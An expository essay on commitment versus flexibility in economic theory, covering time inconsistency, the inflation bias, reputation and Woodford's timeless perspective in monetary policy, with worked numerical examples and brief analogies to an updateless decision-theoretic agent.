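# Commitment versus flexibility in economic theory, and how early an updateless agent should fix its policy

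## What commitment and flexibility mean, and when they conflict

In economics, commitment means removing or penalising one's own future choices in advance, and flexibility means keeping them open to respond to later information. A saver can commit by locking money away until retirement or stay flexible by leaving it in a current account. Governments, central banks, firms and the drafters of constitutions face versions of the same choice, and since the 1950s economists have modelled how tightly to restrict future choices and on what terms. The problem also arises in decision theory for the updateless agent, an idealised decision-maker that acts on whatever policy looked best from an earlier state of information.

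The planner here is whoever decides now what they may do later. Economists call the planner's position *ex ante* before the relevant information arrives and *ex post* afterward. A rule is a binding promise about future action. A simple rule prescribes the same action whatever happens, while a contingent rule specifies in advance what to do in each possible situation. Under discretion, the planner makes no such promise and chooses at each date whatever is best at that date. Stokey (2003) writes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, "Rules imply commitment, while discretion implies its absence."

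Most real institutions fall between full commitment and full flexibility. *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Fischer, 1988) describes a continuum from a central bank with every power and the vague objective of promoting economic well-being to one that must buy government securities every week at a set rate. An institution's position on the continuum depends on how specific its objective is and how directly its actions bring that objective about.

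An agent adopts a binding rule only if it suspects that its later choice will go wrong. The usual reason for this suspicion is time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best today is not the one the agent will want to carry out later. Time inconsistency need not involve surprise or error, since the agent may foresee its change of mind and bind itself for that reason.

### Two dates and three regimes

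Suppose a town council must decide how much water to release from its reservoir in August, and can decide either in spring or when August comes. August is equally likely to be wet or dry, and the council won't know which until then. In spring, it judges that the right release is 2 units if August is wet and 6 if it is dry. The loss from releasing the wrong amount is the square of the error, so an error of 2 units gives a loss of 4. The council also knows that residents will press for more water in August, and that it will then want to release 1 unit more than it thinks right in spring, whatever the weather.

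Under a simple rule, the council fixes one number in spring. The best it can pick is 4, halfway between 2 and 6, which is 2 units off in either kind of summer. The expected loss is ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4. Under discretion, the council waits to see the weather and then gives way to the residents, releasing 3 or 7. It is always 1 unit off, so the loss is 1. Under a contingent rule, the council commits in spring to releasing 2 if August is wet and 6 if it is dry, and the loss is zero.

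So with mild pressure, discretion beats the fixed number. If the pressure instead adds 3 units, discretion gives 5 or 9, for a loss of 9, while the fixed number's loss is still 4. The losses are equal when the pressure adds 2 units, because the fixed number misses by 2 units in each kind of summer. The better choice therefore depends on whether the temptation is larger or smaller than the variation in circumstances that a fixed action ignores. The contingent rule has no loss in either case, since it responds to the weather but not to the residents.

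### The contingent rule that costs nothing

This last result holds well beyond reservoirs, and most models in this field start from it. If a planner can write, verify and enforce a contingent rule at no cost, committing early sacrifices nothing. Anything the planner could do by waiting for news can be written in advance as a rule that gives an action for each piece of news. The planner can also write a better rule, because the temptation has not yet arrived. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) state in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* that if an outside party could observe and verify changes in the needs of a person tempted to overspend, a contract contingent on those changes would remove all temptation and reach the best outcome as judged ex ante.

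According to Fischer, discretion seemed to dominate rules in monetary policy until 1977, because if a rule would stabilise the economy, officials with discretion could follow it and still depart from it when needed. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, refuted this argument by showing that such officials would often not keep following the rule, even with the best intentions.

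Each argument relies on one regime being able to copy the other. Discretion can copy any rule, provided the later chooser still wants to follow it. A contingent rule can copy any pattern of discretionary choices, provided the planner can write the pattern down and make it stick. Amador and colleagues identify two easy cases. Without temptation, leaving every choice open is best, and strictly better than fixing everything. With temptation but no new information, as in many earlier models of self-control, it is best to remove all future choices. The hard cases combine temptation, new information, and some obstacle to writing or enforcing a contingent rule.

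"Best" here means best by the planner's ex ante judgement. In August, under strong pressure, the council would consider a release of 2 in a wet month a mistake. The costless contingent rule does not settle why the spring view should prevail over the August one.

### Four obstacles

Much of the literature concerns private shocks, meaning new information that only the person who acts can see, so a rule cannot refer to it. Suppose the right release depends on how dry the soil is on the town's farms, and nobody outside the council can check. The rule still allows 2 units in a wet month and 6 in a dry one, but it now relies on the council to report which it is. In a wet August, a council under strong pressure wants to release 5 units. Because 6 is closer to 5 than 2 is, it reports a dry month. It therefore releases 6 every year, with an expected loss of ½ × 16 + ½ × 0 = 8, twice that of the fixed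 release. A contingent rule may be worse than a fixed one if no one can verify the condition it depends on.

The same rule still works when the pressure is mild. The council then wants 3 units in a wet month, and because 2 is closer to 3 than 6 is, it reports truthfully. Amador and colleagues prove a similar result for a saver with two possible levels of need, who can still reach the ex ante best outcome if the temptation is weak enough. They add that this depends on the gap between the two levels and fails when needs vary continuously, because the saver can then always claim a slightly higher need. In their account, commitment is valuable because it reduces temptation, and flexibility is valuable because it lets people use information that only they have.

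In other cases the planner cannot name every circumstance in advance. A council that has planned for wet and dry summers may face a burst water main or a wildfire. Flexibility is still valuable in these cases, even though the planner cannot say what it will be needed for. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) formalize this idea in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. They start from how a person ranks sets of options, without specifying a list of future circumstances, and show that, under their conditions, she acts as if she had coherent beliefs about which preferences she might later have. She may not want to indulge some of those preferences, so she can want more options for some contingencies and fewer for others.

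A planner may also list every case but assign the wrong actions because the model behind the rule is wrong. If the reservoir refills more slowly than the council's engineers believe, 6 units is the wrong choice for a dry month, and a binding rule repeats the error every dry year. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, study policy when neither the structure of the economy nor the probabilities of disturbances are well defined. They favour combining a simple, verifiable rule with discretion if time inconsistency is a serious problem and if it is harmful to delay reacting to a rare shock until formal learning about it is complete.

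Doubt about the model does not necessarily favour flexibility, though, because an official with discretion relies on a model too. Fischer describes Milton Friedman's argument that active management could itself destabilise the economy, because monetary policy takes effect after long and variable delays. Friedman therefore favoured a constant growth rate of money. Stokey adds that officials are sometimes misguided, greedy or short-sighted, and that a rule that is hard to change limits the damage they can do.

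Even a well-written rule needs some means of enforcement, which may be expensive or weak. Britain's Bank Act of 1844 strictly limited the notes that the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them. According to Fischer, the Bank lent freely and exceeded the limit in several later crises, and Parliament usually indemnified it afterwards. Individuals have firmer commitment devices, but they pay for them. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, lists insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs whose returns are too low to justify them on other grounds, and says he takes his own nine-month salary in twelve instalments although he could use the interest. If a device is costly enough, a planner with a good contingent rule will do better without the device.

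### Origins of the two ideas

Strotz's article was the first to formalise the wish for fewer options. He imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, gives less weight to later dates, and is free to reconsider. This person will keep to the original plan only if they discount all future dates at a constant rate. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as it will be in 1957, so there is no reason to change the plan. With any other pattern, the relative weights shift as the dates approach. People who don't notice this become what Strotz called spendthrifts. Those who do can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for misbehaviour, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning.

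He discussed uncertainty in his prose but left it out of his mathematics. He thought it needed explaining why people do not precommit more often, and his answer was that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will pay for options that widen their later choices. This is already the conflict between commitment and flexibility, though he did not model the flexibility side.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, models people who first choose among sets of options and later pick one item from the chosen set. They regard a set as at least as good as any of its subsets, and they may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. For example, a traveller who does not yet know whether she will want the beach or the mountains prefers a ticket valid for both. Amador and colleagues note that one can always represent such preferences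 as those of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who expects a shock to her tastes.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, used the same two-stage setting to model a person who prefers to have fewer options. In their example, she chooses a restaurant in the morning, when she prefers a vegetarian dish, knowing that she will crave a hamburger at lunchtime. Suppose the vegetarian meal is worth 10 to her, the hamburger is worth 4, and resisting a hamburger on the menu takes away 3. A restaurant without hamburgers is then worth 10, while one that serves both is worth 7, because she orders the vegetarian dish but has to resist the hamburger. If resisting took away 8, she would order the hamburger, and the restaurant serving both would be worth only 4. An option can therefore make her worse off even when she doesn't choose it. Her preferences stay the same throughout,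 so removing the temptation makes her unambiguously better off, whereas in Strotz's model preferences change over time and each later self's preferences also have a claim to be considered.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people want to bind themselves. *Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer, 2011) reports an experiment by Casari in which subjects chose between $100 soon and $110 later. About 65 per cent took the larger sum when both dates were far off but the smaller one when the first date was near. When Casari offered these subjects the chance to lock in the larger sum, 61.5 per cent accepted if it was free, but only 17.9 per cent if it cost $2. The result supports a real but modest demand for commitment. It does not show why over a third turned down the free device. They may have expected no temptation, or they may have wanted to keep the choice open.

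Neither formal model can describe a person who wants both commitment and flexibility. Kreps assumes that a larger set of options is never worse, which rules out a preference for commitment. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that the value of two sets combined always lies between their separate values, which rules out the traveller's preference for the double ticket. Dekel and colleagues relaxed both restrictions, and Amador and colleagues then put temptation and private shocks into a single savings problem, where the planner has to trade off commitment and flexibility.

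### How much and how early

Most of these models are about how much to commit. In the savings problem of Amador and colleagues, the planner moves once, before the shock, at a date the model fixes, and chooses which options to leave open. How early to commit is a different question, because the information available for writing the rule changes with the date. Suppose that a reliable forecast in May reveals what August will be like, and that the residents have not yet begun to complain. The council can then fix 2 or 6 without a contingent clause and have no loss. Committing to a single number in January gives a loss of 4, and leaving the decision until August under strong pressure gives a loss of 9. Waiting improves the rule until the temptation arrives. Strotz thought that people judge well how to divide spending among future dates if none of them is close, as in a plan that starts a couple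 of years from now. On that view, a planner needs some distance from the temptation, but committing even earlier gains nothing unless other people are already acting on what they expect the planner to do.

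## How a planner with fixed goals comes to abandon its own best plan

A planner can abandon its best plan even if its goals never change, unlike the council in the reservoir example, which in August wanted to release more water than it had thought right in spring. Kydland and Prescott assume a government that has one fixed objective, shared by the public, and knows what effects its actions will have and when. This government still does badly if it chooses the best action at each date, because people decide what to build, save and invest according to what they expect it to do later. Its best plan therefore includes promises that are worth making only because they influence those decisions. Once people have decided, the government gains nothing more from keeping the promises. People who foresee this don't believe the promises.

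Chari (1988), in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, points out that Strotz's problem was different. A person with fixed tastes who acts alone has no reason to depart from a plan that was best at the outset. When tastes are fixed, time inconsistency arises because there is more than one decision-maker.

### Houses, patents and savings

Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. The government would rather that nobody built there, but if houses go up it will build levees to protect them. Suppose that 100 households would each gain 1 by living on the plain, and that each would lose 3 to floods without a levee. A levee costs taxpayers 150. Once the houses are built, the government builds the levee because it costs less than the 300 in flood damage it prevents. A household that expects its neighbours to build therefore builds too. The households gain 100 in total and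 the levee costs 150, so society loses 50. If people had believed that the government would never build a levee, nobody would have built on the plain and society would have avoided this loss. Kydland and Prescott's solution is a law against building there.

Patents raise the same problem. After someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expect this will invent less. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously propose abolishing protection for each invention once it exists. Economists instead ask how long patents should last, and compare rules by their effects on both inventors and buyers. Kydland and Prescott also mention then-current proposals to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. Supporters of the tax argued, correctly, that it could not affect past investment, but firms deciding whether to look for new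 oil would expect the same treatment later.

Chari uses a small model of saving. People can consume their goods now or store them, and each stored unit grows to R units. The government then taxes stored goods and wages to pay for a fixed amount of spending, and the tax on wages discourages work. If the government can commit, it taxes stored goods at 1 − 1/R, the highest rate at which people will still save. With R = 1.25 this is 20 per cent, and people save everything. If it cannot commit, it waits until people have stored their goods and then takes all of them, since the tax can no longer discourage saving and allows a lower tax on wages. People foresee this and save nothing, so the government has to raise all its revenue from wages and everyone is worse off.

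According to Stokey, such cases arise only when people's present choices depend on the policy they expect and also affect others. The second condition explains how a government can fail people who all want the same thing. Each household on the flood plain would prefer an empty plain to a crowded one with a levee built at public expense, but it doesn't bear the full cost of its own house.

Kydland and Prescott put the general point in a two-period model. Let x₁ be what people do first, p₂ the policy that follows, and S the social objective. The best plan satisfies

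(effect of p₂ on S, holding x₁ fixed) + (effect of p₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S) = 0.

Under discretion, the government chooses p₂ after x₁ has been determined, so it sets only the first term to zero. The two policies are the same only if expected policy has no effect on x₁ or x₁ has no effect on S.

### The inflation bias

Kydland and Prescott's main case was the management of inflation and unemployment, where discretion was standard advice, though few people recommended it for patents. Workers and firms agree wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper, firms hire more people and output rises. Expected inflation has no such effect.

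Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, explain why a well-meaning central bank would want to cause such a surprise. Income taxes and unemployment benefits may lead people to work less than is best for society, so extra output is valuable. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. The United States had about $1 trillion of debt in 1981, so each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, roughly as much as it raised in a year by creating money.

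A loss function for the central bank makes the argument precise:

L = (π − πᵉ − K + u)² + aπ²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, K is the gap between normal output and the output the central bank would like, and a is the weight the bank puts on avoiding inflation. The shock u averages zero, and a positive u raises output. People form πᵉ before they know u, and the central bank acts after seeing u.

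Under discretion, the central bank takes πᵉ as given. Minimising L gives (π − πᵉ − K + u) + aπ = 0, so π = (πᵉ + K − u)/(1 + a). People can work this out too, and expect its average value, so πᵉ = (πᵉ + K)/(1 + a), which means πᵉ = K/a. Substituting this back gives

π = K/a − u/(1 + a).

The first part, K/a, is the inflation bias. The central bank wants to surprise people with inflation, they come to expect more of it, and this continues until inflation does so much harm that the bank no longer wants to add to it. Output is no higher on average than it would be with stable prices. The second part is a useful response to shocks, since the bank raises inflation in a slump and lowers it in a boom.

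A simple rule of zero inflation removes both the bias and the response to shocks. The best contingent rule, π = −u/(1 + a), removes only the bias, so people expect zero inflation and the central bank still responds to shocks. With K = 1, a = 2 and v as the variance of u, the expected losses are as follows.

| Regime | Expected loss | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | K² + K²/a + va/(1 + a) | 2.17 | 2.83 |
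| Zero-inflation rule | K² + v | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Best contingent rule | K² + va/(1 + a) | 1.67 | 2.33 |

All three regimes have a loss of K² = 1, because no policy can raise output on average. Discretion adds 0.5 because of the bias, whatever the variance. The zero-inflation rule adds v/3 because it does not respond to shocks. The rule is therefore better than discretion only when the variance is below 1.5. The choice between the council's fixed release and its discretion depended on the same comparison, with the residents' pressure in place of the bias.

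Barro and Gordon's formulas lead to a similar result in a model where the value of a surprise varies from year to year. Discretion does better than a constant zero inflation rate if the variance of that value exceeds the square of its average. Their best contingent rule requires the central bank to "bite the bullet" in ordinary years by allowing less inflation than people expect, even if this causes a recession. This keeps expected inflation at zero, so that a burst of inflation in a war or other emergency still comes as a surprise. It also makes the rule hard to keep. In the worked example, a central bank that people trust to follow the rule would always prefer inflation K/(1 + a), or a third of a point, higher than the rule allows.

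Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone could see when an official broke one. They suggested that Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, which would rule out most discretionary policy. They also simulated a government that repeatedly estimates how firms respond to an investment tax credit, sets the credit that looks best, and estimates again after firms have adapted. In one simulation, results improved for two rounds and then deteriorated, until outcomes were roughly 10 per cent further from target than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the fluctuations grew with every round. They picked the parameters themselves and called their structures "far from a tested theory", so the simulations show that such instability is possible, not that it is common.

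Economists have since proposed arrangements between these extremes, such as conservative central bankers, escape clauses and caps on inflation.

### Reputation in place of a binding rule

A government that deals with the same public year after year may keep an unenforceable promise to avoid losing the public's trust. In Barro and Gordon's model, people believe the announced rule as long as inflation last year matched their expectations. If it did not, they expect the discretionary rate for one year and then trust the government again.

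In the example above, without shocks, keeping a promise of zero inflation gives a loss of 1 each year. Breaking it while people still believe it gives inflation of a third and a loss of 0.67. The following year people expect discretion and the loss is 1.5. The government gains 0.33 now and loses 0.5 a year later. A government that multiplies next year's losses by a discount factor q keeps the promise only if q is at least two-thirds.

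Barro and Gordon assume a different loss, in which the benefit of surprise inflation rises in proportion to the surprise. By breaking a zero-inflation promise, the government then gains exactly as much this year as it loses from the punishment next year. Since it gives next year less weight, it always breaks the promise. It can keep a less ambitious promise, and the lowest inflation rate that people will believe is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times the discretionary rate. With q = 0.9 this is about 5 per cent of the discretionary rate, and with q = 0.5 it is a third. Barro and Gordon expect high inflation in wartime partly because governments then care less about the future.

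Reputation also fails to keep a government to its promises if everyone knows when the relationship will end. In the last year the government has no future trust to lose, so it uses discretion. People know this, so the government has nothing to protect the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Chari finds that promises can be sustained only when the horizon is infinite.

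With an infinite horizon, any inflation rate from the lowest believable one up to the discretionary one can persist if people expect it. Barro and Gordon assume that the government announces the best of these and people go along. The length of the punishment is just as arbitrary. In their basic model, the threat alone deters the government from breaking its promise, so the punishment never happens and the best one lasts forever. They acknowledge that they have no satisfactory way to choose among these equilibria.

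Chari adds that the mechanism requires people's beliefs to change drastically after even a small departure from policy. Nobody can estimate these beliefs from past data, because in equilibrium the departures never happen. A reform that officials consider an improvement might therefore make the public expect a change of regime. He recommends extensive public debate before policy changes, so that officials and the public learn what to expect from each other.

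The public must also be able to see what the central bank does. Stokey discusses a model by Atkeson and Kehoe in which people can observe the exchange rate but can only infer money growth from inflation, which also depends on chance. Under a money-growth policy, people sometimes mistake bad luck for cheating and stop trusting a central bank that kept its word. A central bank that cannot commit may therefore prefer to peg the exchange rate, even if inflation then varies somewhat more. If it could commit, it would choose the instrument that controls inflation more closely.

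### Did the bias cause the inflation of the 1970s?

US inflation reached 10.5 per cent in 1975 and 9.6 per cent in 1981 (Dennis 2003, *Time-Inconsistent Monetary Policies*). In the time-inconsistency account, the oil shocks of the 1970s raised unemployment, so policymakers were more tempted to reduce it through surprise inflation. People expected this, so inflation rose without keeping unemployment down.

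Ireland (1998), in *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation in the United States?*, tested the theory on US quarterly data from 1960 to 1997. The theory predicts that inflation will follow the long-run trend in unemployment if the Federal Reserve has no means of commitment. Ireland found that the two series did share a trend, rising until the early 1980s and then falling. But the theory's predictions about movements from quarter to quarter failed, with a test statistic of 274.9 against a rejection threshold of 29.6, mainly because departures from the long-run relation persisted when they should have been unpredictable.

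The long-run result is weaker evidence than it may seem, since other explanations also fit two series that rise and fall together once. DeLong and Taylor attribute the inflation to mistaken economics. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists and officials came to believe that they could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, and they changed course when this failed. Stokey also lists the inflation of the 1970s as a possible example of well-intentioned but misguided policy. On this explanation, the danger is past if officials have learned their lesson. Ireland replied to DeLong and Taylor that, in the Barro and Gordon model, falling unemployment after the early 1980s was good luck, and that high inflation would return with bad luck unless the Federal Reserve could commit more credibly.

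Later work has not settled the matter. Nonejad's *Reproducing the Results in "Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain…"* obtained Ireland's central results using Bayesian estimation instead. This supports Ireland's calculations but does not test any rival theory. Nonejad's *Time-Consistency Problem and the Behavior of US Inflation from 1970 to 2008* (2013) also imposed the theory on later data and identified two major regimes in Federal Reserve policy, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only luck changed.

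A more basic objection is that competent central bankers do not behave as the model assumes. McCallum, in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argues that a central bank without any means of commitment need not choose discretion. In his account, central bankers would like unemployment to be lower than normal, but they don't try to lower it because they see that trying would be counterproductive. McCallum distinguishes this from the view of Mervyn King, a Bank of England economist, who assumed that central banks have no such wish. In the formula, King sets K to zero, while McCallum keeps K positive and denies that the central bank acts on it. He concludes that a central bank need not trade off commitment against flexibility, because it can respond to shocks without causing high inflation on average.

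The reply is that the central bank in the model already knows that a habit of surprises gives a loss of 1.5 instead of 1. But on any given day people have already formed their expectations, and one more surprise reduces the loss to 0.67. Knowing that the habit is futile gives the bank no reason to refrain today unless today's choice affects future trust, in which case Barro and Gordon's conditions about patience apply. McCallum's central banker does what the best policy requires, much as an updateless agent would, and the dispute is about whether real officials can do this.

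McCallum himself has given a reason why some cannot. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum, 2010), he notes that easier monetary policy raises output and employment within two or three months but raises inflation only after one or two years. Officials who are impatient or under political pressure will therefore tend towards inflationary policy. His remedy is an independent central bank that follows a rule, which may respond to output as well as inflation. He also argues that any lack of commitment affects the government that appoints and instructs the central bank, so independence does not remove the problem entirely.

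Other critics question the assumption that people forecast efficiently. Kydland and Prescott accept that choosing the best policy at each date would be appropriate if people based their forecasts mechanically on past inflation. Whittaker (2001) argues that people have far too little data to learn to forecast efficiently. He finds that when expectations are based on the past, the time-inconsistency problem disappears, and a central bank that cares about its reputation chooses the best policy without a binding rule.

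Even if King is right about what central bankers want, commitment may be useful. Dennis describes models in which firms and workers look ahead when they set prices and wages. After an oil shock, a central bank can reduce inflation at once by promising to keep interest rates high for a long time. Once the promise has worked, the bank has less reason to keep rates high, and people who foresee this raise prices and wages more from the start. The bank then has to raise rates further, which causes more unemployment. In the models that Dennis and Söderström examined, the lack of commitment typically did as much harm as a permanent increase in inflation of 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points.

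## The date from which a plan is judged

If a central bank promises high interest rates after an oil shock and firms hold their prices down in response, the bank would leave the promise out of any new plan it made afterward. The best plan therefore depends on when the bank makes it, even if its goals and its understanding of the economy never change.

Economists usually study this problem in the New Keynesian model, in which firms can change their prices only occasionally. A firm that sets its price today has to consider inflation until its next chance to change it, so inflation in any quarter is

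π = κx + q × (inflation expected next quarter) + u.

Here x is the output gap, the percentage difference between actual output and what output would be if prices adjusted freely. κ is the effect of that gap on inflation, q is a discount factor slightly below 1, and u is a cost shock that averages zero. The bank tries to minimise the discounted sum of π² + λx², where λ is the weight it puts on output. It does not want a positive gap, so there is no inflation bias. Even so, *How Should Monetary Policy Be Conducted in an Era of Price Stability?* (Woodford, 1999) shows that discretion handles shocks badly.

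Under discretion, the bank takes expected inflation as given and weighs lower inflation against lost output, which leads it to set

π = −(λ/κ)x.

A bank that can commit may also promise low inflation for next quarter, so that firms raise their prices less now. Its best plan is

π = −(λ/κ)(x − x₋₁),

where x₋₁ is the previous quarter's output gap. After a quarter of weak output, the bank keeps inflation lower than it would by then like, because firms' expectation that it would do so restrained prices during the shock.

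Suppose that λ, κ and q are all 1 and that a single cost shock of 1 arrives in quarter 0.

| Quarter | Discretion: output gap | Discretion: inflation | Commitment: output gap | Commitment: inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

The total loss is 0.50 under discretion and 0.38 under commitment. The committed bank spreads a milder slump over several quarters, and prices gradually return to where they started. With Woodford's more realistic parameter values, the expected loss is 0.84 under discretion and 0.65 under commitment.

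### The exception for the first quarter

In the first quarter of the committed plan only, the bank ignores the previous output gap and sets π = −(λ/κ)x, the same formula as under discretion. Firms made their earlier decisions before the plan existed, so the bank gains nothing by acting as they might have hoped.

The bank could say the same in any later quarter. If it draws up a new plan in quarter 1 of the example, it treats that quarter as the first, sets the output gap and inflation to zero, and avoids the remaining loss of 0.09. A bank that makes a new plan every quarter, each time assuming that people will believe it, does worse than one that knowingly uses discretion. In quarter 0 it accepts an output gap of only −0.38 because it assumes that firms expect prices to fall. Firms that know it will make a new plan next quarter expect no such fall, so inflation is 0.62 and the loss is 0.53.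 Woodford found this flaw in a forecasting procedure that the economist Lars Svensson had recommended to central banks.

The first-quarter exception matters more if the bank would like output above normal. The bank then begins with a burst of stimulus and inflation and promises to phase it out. Taxes on capital follow a similar pattern, starting very high and falling toward zero. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, sum up such a promise as "zero taxes, but not yet". Economists call this kind of plan a Ramsey plan, after Frank Ramsey's work on taxation.

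Svensson asked what was special about date zero. The only difference between quarter 0 and quarter 60 may be that the bank did its calculations in quarter 0. Brendon and Ellison also quote Woodford's later worry that the public will watch how the bank reasons and conclude that it will always want to create inflation "just this time". McCallum, in *What Is the Proper Perspective for Monetary Policy Optimality?*, calls the committed plan "strategically incoherent".

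### The timeless perspective

Woodford's solution is for the bank to follow the rule it would have wished to commit to at a date far in the past. He calls this the timeless perspective. The bank applies π = −(λ/κ)(x − x₋₁) in every quarter, including the one in which it adopts the rule.

The reason for going far back is clear from the committed plan's formula for output. If the bank would like an output gap of x*, then n quarters after the plan begins it chooses

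x = μⁿ⁺¹x* − c(uₙ + μuₙ₋₁ + … + μⁿu₀),

where c is a positive constant and μ lies between 0 and 1. The first term is the opening stimulus, which works only because people formed their expectations before the plan began. The terms in brackets are the bank's responses to shocks, and they stop at the shock that hit in the plan's first quarter. As the start date moves further into the past, the stimulus fades to nothing and the list of shocks extends back indefinitely. No trace of the start date remains. The wish for extra output also disappears from the formula, so a bank that has this wish follows the same rule as one that does not.

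The imagined date in the past does not limit what the bank may know. Woodford says that a bank that adopts a better model should follow the policy it would have wanted to promise if it had always had that model. It need not honour forecasts from a model it has discarded, or promises made before economists understood that unemployment tends to return to a normal rate. He compares the imagined commitment to the fictitious contract in John Rawls's theory of justice, and an updateless agent reasons in a similar way. The bank can therefore recalculate its policy at every meeting, and will reach the same rule as long as its model and goals don't change.

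Adding up the rule's changes over time gives a simpler form, x = −(κ/λ)(p − p*), where p is the (log) price level and p* is a fixed target. The bank lets output fall below normal whenever prices are above target, and does not need to identify the cost shocks. Giannoni and Woodford's *Optimal Interest-Rate Rules* (2002) derives rules for a wider class of models that likewise remain optimal whatever the statistical pattern of the shocks.

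*Discretion Rather Than Rules?* (Sauer 2010) separates two kinds of time inconsistency in the committed plan. First, the bank would choose a different plan if it repeated the same calculation later. Second, the bank can gain in any quarter by switching to discretion while people still trust it. The timeless perspective removes only the first kind. In quarter 1 of the example, a bank that follows the timeless rule still loses 0.09 by keeping its word.

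Woodford doubts that central banks need penalties to resist temptation. He argues that assuming they do means treating rational people as incapable of self-control or ethical behaviour. He points out that most industrial countries brought inflation down in the 1980s, although the temptation to inflate had not obviously gone away. Like McCallum's similar argument about the inflation bias, this shows that central banks can resist a temptation, but not that they would keep a promise to prolong a slump, as the timeless rule requires.

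### Starting points and averages

Adopting the timeless rule can also be a mistake. Suppose that in the same example the output gap was −1 last quarter, nobody then expected the bank to adopt the rule, and there is no shock today. Under discretion the bank sets inflation and the output gap to zero and has no loss. Under the timeless rule it sets an output gap of −0.38 and inflation of −0.62, and the total loss as both return to zero is 0.62. The bank acts as if it were keeping an earlier promise, but it made none, so no promise restrained prices last quarter. The rule then reduces the loss from each later shock of size 1 by 0.12, so it takes just over five such shocks to make up for the initial loss.

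Dennis (2008), in *When is Discretion Superior to Timeless Perspective Policymaking?*, finds that with his parameter values, discretion is better than the timeless rule if last quarter's gap exceeded about half a per cent in either direction. In Sauer's benchmark, a gap of 1.5 per cent combined with a cost shock of 1 per cent is enough. Sauer concludes that for any timeless rule, some starting points are bad enough to make discretion better. If last quarter's gap was zero, the timeless rule and the committed plan are the same in this model, and both do better than discretion. A bank that intends to adopt the rule therefore has a reason to wait until output is close to normal.

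Supporters of the timeless rule usually compare policies by their average loss over the long run, which removes the influence of any particular starting point. On this measure McCallum and Nelson, in *Timeless perspective vs. discretionary monetary policy in forward-looking models*, found the rule at least as good as discretion in every case they examined. But Blake (2001), in *A Timeless Perspective on Optimality in Forward-Looking Rational Expectations Models*, shows that this is not always so. The committed plan discounts the cost of keeping a promise, because that cost comes a quarter after the benefit. A long-run average counts every quarter equally. Minimising it gives a slightly different rule,

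π = −(λ/κ)(x − qx₋₁).

Blake proposed an alternative of this kind, as did Jensen and McCallum, and *Optimal Monetary Policy Rules from a Timeless Perspective* gives a formal justification for it. The difference is small in practice because q is usually about 0.99 for a quarter. Sauer finds that Woodford's rule has a higher long-run average loss than discretion only if q falls below 0.839, if the weight on output exceeds 5.28, or if less extreme values combine, such as q = 0.97 with very rigid prices and a weight of 0.25. Most economists use a weight between 0.01 and 0.25.

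Dennis rejects the long-run average because a bank knows its situation when it chooses a policy. In the long run the timeless rule and the committed plan lead to identical behaviour, so the average leaves out the loss from adopting the rule partway through. He instead treats the current shocks as known and averages only over the past commitments that the bank might have to honour. By this measure, discretion tends to do better when inflation responds weakly to output, because the bank then needs large output gaps to control inflation, and each gap binds it in the following quarter. Dennis obtains similar results in a larger model with sticky wages and investment.

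A long-run average is suitable for comparing rules that have been in force for a long time, whereas a bank deciding whether to adopt a rule now must also count the losses during the transition. Woodford's argument shows which rule a bank would like people always to have expected, but not that adopting it today is worth those losses.

### Policies that no later date would agree to replace

Brendon and Ellison question whether a plan that was best from one date, however distant, has any merit at later dates. They cite models of social insurance in which the planner values everyone equally but must preserve incentives to work. The plan that is best from the first date permanently rewards people who are lucky early on and penalises the rest. Over time, almost everyone's consumption falls towards zero.

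Their alternative compares policies across dates. One policy dominates another at a given date if policymakers at that date and every later date would all strictly prefer to switch from the second to the first, and if the advantage does not vanish in the distant future. A policy is time-consistently undominated if no other feasible policy dominates it at any date. Some policies pass this weaker test, although no policy can be the best at every date.

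They illustrate it with a bank that wants output 5 per cent above normal in an economy without shocks, with q = 0.96, κ = 0.024 and λ = 0.048. The loss is π² + λ(x − 5)², where π is inflation and x is output relative to normal, both in per cent. The last column gives the discounted average of this loss.

| Policy | Inflation | Output gap | Average loss from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2.31 | 3.85 | 5.39 |
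| Timeless rule | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Best constant policy | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.06 |
| Committed plan | 0.88, falling to 0 | 4.56, falling to 0 | 0.85, rising to 1.20 |

The best constant policy dominates discretion and the timeless rule because its loss is lower at every date. The committed plan has the lowest loss at the start, so nothing dominates it then, but policymakers from about the seventeenth period on would all prefer the constant policy. Brendon and Ellison compare the timeless rule to a permanent hangover without the party, because the bank keeps inflation at zero to support expectations in an earlier period that no policymaker ever got to enjoy. The rule that minimises the long-run average loss also gives the constant policy here, once it is written in terms of the gap between output and its target.

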